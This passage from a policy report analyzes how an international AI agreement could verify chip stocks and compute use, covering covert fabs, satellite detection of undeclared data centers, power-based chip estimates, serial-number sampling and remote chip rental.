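A state could easily hide 670 wafers a month in a known fab, so it has little reason to build a secret one unless inspectors are already in the known ones. A secret fab would also be hard to hide. A large advanced fab typically costs over $10 billion, takes years to build, employs thousands of people, draws 100 megawatts or more and uses millions of liters of water a day. It needs extremely clean air and a steady supply of specialized gases and chemicals.

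A plant making 670 wafers a month could be much smaller, and its power and water use might look like an ordinary factory's. Its equipment would be harder to hide because even a small fab needs nearly every kind of chipmaking machine. McGuire (2025), in testimony to Congress, put equipment at 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Much of it comes from a few foreign companies, which also supply parts and maintenance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests checking those companies' sales for undeclared purchases and using satellites to look for construction.

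Tracking chipmaking equipment is less reliable in China than it would be in a country without a chip industry. SMIC makes its advanced chips without EUV lithography, and the older Dutch machines that China has been able to import are good enough. China has so many of these machines that a few missing ones might not be noticed. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala note that companies can have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them to any fab later. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, whose sales would not appear in any foreign sales records.

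The staff may be the bigger risk for the state. Few engineers know how to run an advanced process, and their colleagues might notice if several hundred of them left for an undisclosed project. Scher and Thiergart think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build and that whistleblower programs might be enough to expose one.

A fab would be harder to hide than a data center for the chips it made, even if the fab used less electricity. A data center needs mostly ordinary equipment, and its owner can split it among many buildings or put it in an existing industrial site. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala estimated that China could convert an aluminum mill with a multi-gigawatt substation into a data center in under six months. A fab is much harder to split, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and has to stay clean between them.

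### What unaudited production adds each year

A mistake in the first count happens once, but unaudited production adds to the unaccounted stock every year. Suppose, to take an invented case, that inspectors find every existing chip when an agreement starts. The state then makes 1 million H100e a year and reports 80% of it, a shortfall smaller than the disagreement over Huawei's output in 2025. If 10% of the hidden chips fail each year, the hidden stock grows as follows:

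| End of year | Hidden H100e |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 380,000 |
| 3 | 542,000 |
| 5 | 819,000 |

If the state could safely run only 150,000 H100e at undeclared sites, facility detection would become the limit on its undeclared compute within a year. The longer it kept auditors out, the more verification would depend on finding data centers.

If the state spread its chips over sites too small to find, the growing hidden stock would set the limit instead, and the verifier would have to inspect the plants that make the chips. Auditors at SMIC and CXMT could keep new chips out of the hidden stock, and they would have far fewer buildings to visit than inspectors looking for data centers. China might refuse to allow these audits. Other countries could still limit the machines and memory it buys, but that would restrict production without verifying it.

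### Whether China's output will stay small

The case for worrying less about these chips is that existing export controls already keep Chinese production low. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, the share would stay around 1% through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the share would reach only 11%. CEIAS judges that China's processor fabrication is three to five years behind TSMC's and that its prototype EUV machines are most likely far from reliable.

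These are good reasons to doubt that China will catch up with Nvidia by 2030, but a treaty verifier also has to worry about much smaller quantities. One percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100e, enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 H100s. As with chips hidden before an agreement, even a small percentage matters if declared computing stops growing.

The quantity may not stay small either. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, compared with about 15.7 million in the whole world at the end of 2025. An outsider who could account for 95% of Huawei's 2030 production would still miss 600,000 to 900,000 H100e.

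Forecasts of China's limits have also become outdated quickly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, half of them with slower memory instead. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models, and Epoch AI agrees that it reduces the range of tasks the chips do well. The HBM shortage therefore limits China's output of good training chips more than its total output of AI chips.

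Huawei has moved up the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can slow China's efforts but not stop them. It also reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that a network of over 2,000 Chinese companies was working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

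Export controls on finished chips keep China's total down, but they also make verification harder by encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which outsiders are least able to count. Inspectors can check a foreign sales record when a Chinese company buys legally from Nvidia, but not when it buys from Huawei. Controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM have less of this drawback because they also limit production in China.

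## Finding undeclared data centers from outside

If a state has chips that appear in no records, a verifier can only try to find where they run. Suppose the hidden stock is 1.5 million H100e, the AI Futures Project's median estimate for China. That is about the capacity of the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. Outsiders would very probably notice a secret data center of that size, but they would have far more trouble finding the same chips spread across 300 buildings that look like small factories.

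### What open observers have found

The best public evidence on searching from outside comes from Epoch AI's survey. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites in November 2025, which together had the computing capacity of about 2.5 million H100 chips, or roughly 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By mid-September 2026, the survey covered 86 sites and 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

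The researchers usually start with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse, they look for the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They get more details from permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which local governments often publish.

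Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, so the other 54% of the world's capacity doesn't measure how often a search fails. It acknowledges that some sites are too obscure for any news story or database to mention, and that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Amazon's standard buildings are another blind spot, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

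The 46% figure is also not a detection rate for secret sites, since these owners were not hiding from a verifier. Many American developers do no more than keep their names off the paperwork. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Meta operating as "Wildcat LLC".

Coverage is much thinner in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. But satellites work well there once analysts know where to look. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began after an official ceremony. Epoch AI judged the first building operational in June 2025, partly because images showed colored smears over its cooling fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so moving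 blades leave smears. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100e.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two known sites in more detail. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, unless Khazna meant something else. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, but the company had been offered permits for 15.

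Satellite images are thus good for exposing a false statement about a known site, but according to the study they are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because even very large halls can look too generic. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards that could have been for almost any kind of building.

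Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI, and they have spies. They would still need something to tell them which county to search.

### A cluster that draws six megawatts

Scher and Thiergart's cluster of 5,000 H100s, at about 6 megawatts, is far smaller than anything in these surveys. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but there is a physical reason to expect smaller data centers to be harder to detect.

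A data center of 10,000 H100e typically has an array of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. That is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, the whole data center fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A 5,000-chip cluster lies between the two larger sizes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could fairly easily disguise any cooling equipment that still made it recognizable. They also doubt that electricity supply would be an obstacle, noting that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more.

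The type of chip also affects how much power a data center needs. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100e to power its computing hardware, while Horinger, which has older Huawei chips, uses about 2.1. A cluster of 5,000 H100e would therefore need around 4 megawatts with chips like those in Colossus 2 and more than 10 with chips like Horinger's. A state that relies on domestically made chips avoids the sales records, but for now its data centers are easier to spot because they need more power.

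An undeclared data center could be hidden among many others. The usual estimate of 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide dates from 2023, with a 70% interval of 335 to 1,325. It was probably too low even then. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 "large" and "hyperscale" data centers in China alone in 2023, though those categories may not match the 10-megawatt threshold. After three years of heavy construction, a safer guess is well over 1,000 worldwide.

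### Splitting the chips among more sites

Spreading chips out makes each site harder to find but gives the verifier more sites to find. With 1.5 million H100e in clusters of 5,000:

1,500,000 ÷ 5,000 = 300 sites

300 × 6 MW = 1.8 gigawatts

Suppose that the verifier has a 1% chance of discovering each site in any year, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one in a year is:

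1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A project with 100,000 H100e needs only 20 sites, and the chance falls to:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A search with little chance of finding any single building could still expose a very large project. The smaller project would probably go undetected in its first year, but its risk of detection would reach 63% over five years.

The same arithmetic gives F, the computing capacity that a state can host at undeclared sites at a risk it accepts. That risk is the chance that the verifier finds at least one site within a year. The table shows F for clusters of 5,000 H100e.

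| Yearly chance of finding each site | F if the state accepts a 5% risk | F if it accepts a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25,000 H100e | 175,000 H100e |
| 0.1% | 255,000 H100e | 1,780,000 H100e |

In three of the four cases, a state with 1.5 million hidden H100e has more chips than it can run without too much risk of detection, so facility detection limits its covert capacity. In the fourth case it can run them all, and only better chip accounting would reduce that capacity. Which method matters more depends heavily on whether the chance of detecting each site is nearer 1% or 0.1%, and there is no good evidence for either number.

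Splitting the chips further helps the state only if each site's risk of detection falls faster than its size. Suppose the state uses 3,000 sites of 500 H100e. If each has a tenth of the original risk, 0.1%, the chance that the verifier finds at least one is still 95%. If each has a hundredth, 0.01%, the chance drops to 26%. Visible traces may well shrink that fast as sites get smaller. But 3,000 sites also need 3,000 leases or government buildings, and people to repair the servers, any of whom might reveal them.

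The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the chance of finding each site is independent of the others. A state would probably use the same design, suppliers and cover story for all its sites. Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of learning to recognize the design, and would then have a 10% chance of finding each site. Otherwise it finds none. The average chance per site is still 1%, but the chance of finding any of the 300 sites falls from 95% to 10%. If the verifier does learn to recognize the design, it finds about 30 of them. For the 20-site project, the chance of finding any site falls only from 18% to 9%, so the independence assumption matters more for the larger project.

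The risk of detection also changes over time. The Federation of American Scientists found satellite images more useful for following construction than for watching a finished data center, because little changes outside once it is running. Teague and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data centers on the seabed, where a verifier's best chance is to watch the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. An underground site is easier to maintain than an underwater one and its construction is easier to hide, though it may be easier to detect once it is finished. If a site is most likely to be found during construction, one that goes undetected for its first two years may be much safer in its third, which would make the 63% figure too high. Moving into an existing building also avoids much of the early risk.

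### False alarms

A search that flags more hidden sites will usually also flag more buildings without AI clusters. In electricity records, an AI cluster is a large load that hardly varies between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories look much the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, nearly six times what the 300 hidden clusters would draw.

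Suppose a country has 10,000 innocent buildings that resemble a 6-megawatt cluster, and a combination of images and power data flags 5% of them and 80% of the hidden data centers. If there are 300 hidden data centers, the flagged list contains 240 of them and 500 false alarms, and inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one. If there are only 20, the list contains 16 of them and the same 500 false alarms. Inspectors who made 18 random visits a year, the number New START allowed, would then have about a 44% chance of finding at least one.

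The assumed sensor performance is optimistic for buildings this small. If the sensors flagged only 10% of the 20 hidden sites, the list would include two of them, and 18 visits would have about a 7% chance of finding at least one.

Requiring owners to declare ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines would shorten the list of suspected sites. But the declarations would need checking, and a state could put its AI chips inside a declared mine. Better sensors may help more. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat in patches 3.5 meters across, which might let analysts tell a warm data hall from a cool warehouse. Telling a data hall from a cryptocurrency mine would be harder, since both turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

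### From a suspicion to a finding

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open sources most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A verifier could use suppliers' records to narrow the list of sites to inspect, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and the manufacturers know where they delivered them. A supposed furniture factory that has bought enough cooling equipment for 6 megawatts of servers, for example, would be a good candidate for inspection.

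Suppliers' records are especially promising for detecting a large project because they can reveal many sites at once. On Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs about $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, excluding the servers, so 300 clusters drawing 1.8 gigawatts would cost very roughly $20 billion. A state could divide the orders among front companies or buy from domestic manufacturers that won't share their records with foreigners. Domestic buying is a serious weakness of this method in China, which makes most of this equipment itself.

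The decisive step is a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice and the state has agreed in advance not to refuse. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member requested one in the first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse another state when inspectors might find only an empty building, and each false alarm makes the next request harder.

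Fast inspection matters more for chips than for chemicals or uranium, which leave residues. A cluster of 5,000 H100s fits in 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes, which a few trucks could remove. If the state has a week's notice, inspectors may find a hall with heavy power cables and a cooling plant but no computers. The verifier would do better to have satellites or its own staff watching the exits from the moment it requests an inspection.

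Even if inspectors arrive in time, finding 5,000 unregistered H100s would not prove that a national program exists. It would prove a violation if the agreement requires registration, but the government could blame a smuggler or a university, and in some cases that would be true.

A verifier that finds one site also learns little about how many others exist. With the 1% chance per site, it would have a 17% chance of finding exactly one site in a year if there were 20 sites and a 15% chance if there were 300. To learn more, investigators would have to follow the evidence inside, such as serial numbers from a batch whose other chips are also missing, network links to other addresses, or invoices for 40 identical cooling plants. Closing the site would remove only a twentieth of the project's chips if there were 20 sites and a three-hundredth if there were 300.

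### Threatening the sites that rivals can see

A state might try to deter a rival's AI project without any treaty or inspectors. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They argue that sabotage is easy enough that the great powers already face this threat.

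The proposal needs no record of chips, but rivals must be able to see the project they are threatening. Frontier projects are getting easier to see because their data centers are growing, and there is no known way to make a gigawatt site inconspicuous. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Critics reply that seeing a data center does not reveal what it is computing. A site serving ordinary customers looks the same from orbit as one training a system its rivals would consider intolerable, so the attacker has to guess when a project has crossed the line. A breakthrough in algorithms might not show at all. Critics also worry that a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data center could start a war. And the threat of a strike gives states a reason to disperse their chips or put them underground, which would remove the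 visibility that deterrence depends on.

That last objection is the most serious when it comes to covert projects. With 16 real sites on a list of 516, an attacker who struck a flagged building at random would hit an innocent one 97% of the time. Unlike inspectors who visit the wrong building, a government that bombs a cold store can't recover from the mistake.

Driving a project into hiding may slow it down even if no one finds it. Larsen reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If fear of sabotage or discovery kept a state from running more than a tenth of its chips, its rivals would gain much time.

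## Checking declared chip counts against power and heat

A verifier can know where a data center is without knowing how many chips are inside. A declared site's owner may have added undeclared racks or moved declared chips elsewhere. Counting every chip would settle the question, but it is slow and intrusive. Measuring the site's electricity use or heat output is a quicker check, because chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat.

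The verifier first works out how much power the declared chips should use:

expected load = chips × rated power per chip × load factor × cooling overhead

The rated power includes each chip's share of its server and network. An Nvidia server with eight H100s has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW per chip.

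The load factor is the average power draw as a share of rated power. It differs from utilization because a chip running at 40% of its peak speed can still draw most of its rated power.

The cooling overhead is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1.10 for AI data centers in 2025.

Suppose a site declares 50,000 H100s and is training a model at a load factor of 76%:

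50,000 × 1.45 kW × 0.76 × 1.10 ≈ 61 MW

That is about 1.2 kW per chip, or roughly 60 MW in total. If the meter reads 120 MW, the owner needs to explain the difference. A reading of 66 MW is much harder to interpret, because every number in the formula except the declared count is uncertain.

### How far off the estimate can be

The load factor causes the most trouble because it depends on what the chips are doing. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the metered power use of one server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The last column of the table scales these results to 50,000 chips, using the same overheads as above.

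| Work | Power of one server (kW) | Load of 50,000 H100s (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 15 |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 37 |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 49 |
| Training a language model | 7.92 | 62 |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 | 66 |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 | 80 |

The same chips could therefore draw from 15 to 66 MW. The load changed by a third even between the two image classifier runs, which differed only in how many images the server processed at once.

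A verifier who knows what the site is running can estimate its power use more accurately. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven measurements with data from a cloud company's training runs on up to 64 servers. Power estimates based on the manufacturer's rating were wrong by 27–37% on average. A model that also used the number of operations each server had to perform was wrong by about 11%. But the verifier would have to get that number from the owner or find some way to check it.

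Owners can also limit how much power their chips draw. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Each can draw up to 1,200 watts, but the engineers found that they would get the most computing out of the site by limiting each to 80% of that and installing more of them. A verifier who assumed the full 1,200 watts would expect about 20 MW too much:

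83,000 × 240 W ≈ 20 MW

Operators can adjust these limits while the site is running, so they could add chips and keep the total load the same by running each chip a little slower.

The cooling overhead varies from site to site. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.4 for companies other than the very large cloud providers. A site that needs 60 MW at an overhead of 1.10 would need 76 MW at 1.40 to run the same computing equipment. The overhead also changes with the weather. Meta set aside about a tenth of each main switchboard's capacity for cooling, but the cooling sometimes needed more than planned on summer days.

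Suppose the verifier can predict the servers' power to within 11%, and is 10% unsure of both the cooling overhead and the power that other computing equipment uses. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 18%. An uncertainty of 20% is therefore realistic even for a fairly well-informed verifier. At the 60 MW site, that is:

20% × 60 MW = 12 MW, or 10,000 chips

This is twice the size of the 5,000-chip cluster that worries Scher and Thiergart. The check would catch an owner who declared 50,000 chips and ran 100,000, but it cannot replace counting the chips. The error is a percentage, so it amounts to more chips at larger sites. At Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100e, a 20% error would be 295,000 H100e.

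### Estimating power from outside

An electricity meter measures a site's load far more accurately than a formula predicts it, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring power use requires the cooperation of the utility, which in many countries belongs to the state under inspection. Without meter readings, a foreign verifier has to estimate the site's power use from what is visible outside.

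Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, then multiplies by the number of units. To estimate the power of the computing equipment, it then allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Estimating a data center's cooling capacity from its cooling equipment can work very well. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. This was one of only two cases in which Epoch AI could determine the true cooling capacity, and its estimate was very close in both. When it compared its results with less direct evidence, such as a known number of chips, they were 77% to 118% of the reference value.

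Those figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference values. Epoch AI more cautiously judges that 80% of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the site with 50,000 chips, that is like not knowing whether it has enough power for 36,000 chips or 70,000.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The first Colossus site in Memphis has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for it ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity was 300 megawatts.

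Using several kinds of evidence narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six figures for the power of each building, some from direct reports and some from its own models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In Memphis, the utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one large substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that another substation of about the same size could supply a similar amount, and the utility's plans were consistent with this.

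Pilz and colleagues tested the calculation in the other direction, from chips to power. They multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, by 2.03 to account for other hardware, and by the cooling overhead, then compared the results with the power figures some owners had reported. For the 200,000 chips at Colossus, this method gives about 313 MW, close to the 300 MW that xAI requested from the utility.

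Across all the sites with reported figures, the correlation between the estimates and the owners' figures was 0.97. This doesn't show that the estimates were precise, because the sites differ so much in size that even a crude method would rank them correctly. The correlation would also be just as high if every estimate were twice the true value. The owners' figures were also inconsistent, since some may have included cooling and others not.

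All these methods estimate how much power a site could use, which is usually more than it does use. The owner of 50,000 H100s might build for their full rating of 80 MW. An analyst who divided that by 1.2 kW per chip would estimate about 67,000 chips, which is 17,000 too many. Racks may also be empty. For a new building at Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips but counts only 76% of it, because that is the reported share of racks in use in the area.

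Analysts look for other signs of whether equipment is running. In March 2026, one Horinger building had water vapor above its cooling towers. Another had none and still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI concluded it was not yet fully in operation.

Thermal images can show the same thing more directly. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu (2025) released a heat image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* quotes SatVu's claim that the image shows "which substations and cooling systems are under load". Such an image would help a verifier check whether a declared hall was switched on.

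Converting a thermal image into megawatts is much harder. A roof may be warm from the sun, and cooling towers release much of their heat as water vapor. SatVu's newer satellite, HotSat-2, senses only mid-wave infrared. Teague and colleagues note that measuring the absolute temperature of the sea takes a pair of longer-wave channels to correct for moisture in the air. Satellites with both channels see far less detail. A thermal image is therefore better for comparing two halls on the same day than for counting the chips in either.

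Where a site generates its own electricity, the exhaust is further evidence of how much power it uses. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used the satellite instrument TEMPO to estimate emissions from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. The researchers tested their method on seven American power plants that measure their own emissions. At Colossus 2, emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that only some of the turbines were running. Turbines with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides would be harder to monitor this way.

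### When the load is too high or too low

A load well above the expected range may mean that the site has undeclared chips, but it may also come from ordinary servers, hot weather or inefficient cooling. Meters inside the building can help identify the cause. Baker and colleagues suggest putting one on each server's power supply unit. Measuring closer to the chips reduces error because the verifier has to subtract the power used by less other equipment, but metering individual chips might require changes to the servers.

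With enough meters, the verifier can add up the readings for the declared servers, the cooling and everything else on the site, then subtract the total from the power coming in. It no longer has to predict how much power the chips should draw. Suppose cable and transformer losses and meter errors leave 3% of the 60 MW uncertain. That is 1.8 MW, or 1,500 chips, a much smaller error than 10,000 chips.

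This balance depends on accurate meters. Meta's engineers found that the power supplies in their racks consistently reported more power than the racks used, so they corrected the readings with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. An owner could also cheat by bypassing the meters. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the readings with the site's cooling and electrical equipment. To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors could read the meters only on site and under supervision.

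If the load is below the expected range, chips may have left or never arrived, or they may be idle or doing light work. An idle server draws almost a quarter as much power as one training a language model, so 10,000 missing chips would reduce the load by about as much as 13,000 idle ones. Cameras at the doors could show whether racks have left since the last inspection, but not whether they arrived in the first place.

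A verifier could distinguish missing chips from idle ones by asking the owner to run every declared chip at full load for an hour, since only chips that are present would draw power. The test also removes most of the uncertainty about the workload. In the Brookhaven measurements, the server drew 8.43 kW during a stress test of the whole machine. Similar servers belonging to the cloud company peaked at up to 8.76 kW during training, about 4% more. An error of that size at the example site would be 2,000 chips.

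Controlling a cluster's power in this way is practical. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a cluster that changed its power use to offset a surge in electricity demand. The researchers used Nvidia's software to read the GPUs' power every second and checked the readings against meters on the racks. A verifier would rely on the meters, since the owner controls the software.

The first full-load test would be most useful if it coincided with a full count. The verifier could then compare later tests with that result, and any constant error would cancel out. If the load were repeatable to within 2%, the verifier could notice a loss of somewhat more than 1,000 chips. That may be optimistic, since temperature also matters. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

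The test interrupts the owner's work, so a verifier could not demand it often. It also reveals little about undeclared chips, because the owner can switch them off for an hour. Electric heaters can draw as much power as chips, so the verifier should also require the owner to run a calculation on the chips and return the answers.

### Checking serial numbers

For missing chips, a small random sample is far more sensitive than any estimate of power. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 declared chips, or 500, are absent. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

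1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Chips missing out of 50,000 | Share | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | About 2,900 |
| 500 | 1% | About 300 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 14 |

Checking 14 chips would therefore probably reveal a loss that an estimate of power with a 20% error could miss.

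This works only if inspectors choose each chip separately, because an owner who removes chips will probably remove whole servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would be quicker and would cover 304 chips, but if 1% of the servers were gone, the sample would have only about a 32% chance of including one of them. Inspectors would need to look for 300 different servers, though checking one chip in each would be enough.

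Inspectors should also wait until they are in the hall to name the chips they want to check, because a truck could bring a few servers back from a nearby site within hours. They should read each chip's identity electronically rather than trust its label.

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If 1% are away for repair, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, and the owner should be able to produce the paperwork. A verifier who finds none missing from the sample can be 95% confident that fewer than about 500 chips are gone.

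To find chips that the owner didn't declare, inspectors have to start from the racks, choosing random positions and checking whether the chips there are on the list. If 5,000 undeclared H100s stood among the 50,000 declared ones, one in eleven chips would be undeclared, and inspectors who checked 32 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the undeclared chips.

The owner might instead keep the undeclared chips in a room that inspectors have never seen, so no sample would include them. But 5,000 H100s would still need about 6 MW. If inspectors could use the site's meters to account for all but 1.8 MW of its power, that extra load would give them good reason to look for the room.

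## Knowing where chips are and knowing what they compute

Serial numbers and power readings can show that a declared site holds the chips on its list, but not what those chips are computing. A verifier may want to establish three different things about a chip:

1. It exists and appears in the record.
2. It is at a known place.
3. It is doing permitted work.

A chip's import record is weak evidence of its location, and its location is weak evidence of what it computes. Import records listed Megaspeed GPUs that Nvidia did not find at the company's sites. An H100 in a declared data center can have the right serial number and pass every location check while it trains a model that an agreement forbids.

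*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data center would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computing. That is true of an occasional visit, but a chip's power use while it is running gives some clues about what it is computing.

### Chips rented from another country

A developer in Shanghai can rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia over the internet. The chips pass every location check, but the developer still gets the computing power that US export controls were meant to deny it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that by November, Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure Nvidia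 computing capacity abroad and were worried about a bill on remote access that had passed the House.

The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster. The cloud provider can't learn this from the chips and has to find it out from contracts, payments and company registers. Gottheimer's bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let American providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This helps only if a provider notices signs of misuse and is willing to lose the customer.

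A developer could also rent 500 chips from each of ten providers, so that none of them sees a large training run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this "compute structuring". Detecting it would require each provider to recognize training on its own chips and someone to combine the reports.

Renting does give the verifier one advantage. A customer cannot falsify the chips' readings as easily as a developer that owns its chips could, because the provider controls the servers' underlying software.

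### What the unverified hours could do

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could log its chips' work, let a verifier check the log, and then argue that too few "unverified chip hours" remain for a violation. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s and the verifier can account for 95% of their running time over a year. The rest equals 5,000 chips running all year:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

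That is about six times the European Union's threshold. It is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which was also the US federal reporting threshold until January 2025, but two such sites would exceed it. To keep unverified work at the site under 10²⁵ FLOP a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2% of the chip-hours. Even an honest operator might struggle to document that much, since jobs crash and engineers run quick tests.

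The operator could also use all 100,000 chips for 18 days instead of 5,000 for a year. The total computing is the same, but the run finishes much sooner and is more conspicuous while it lasts.

Five percent of the world's 15.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be 785,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by then. Unverified work at declared sites can therefore be a bigger problem than missing chips, even if every declared chip is where it should be.

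### Re-running part of the work

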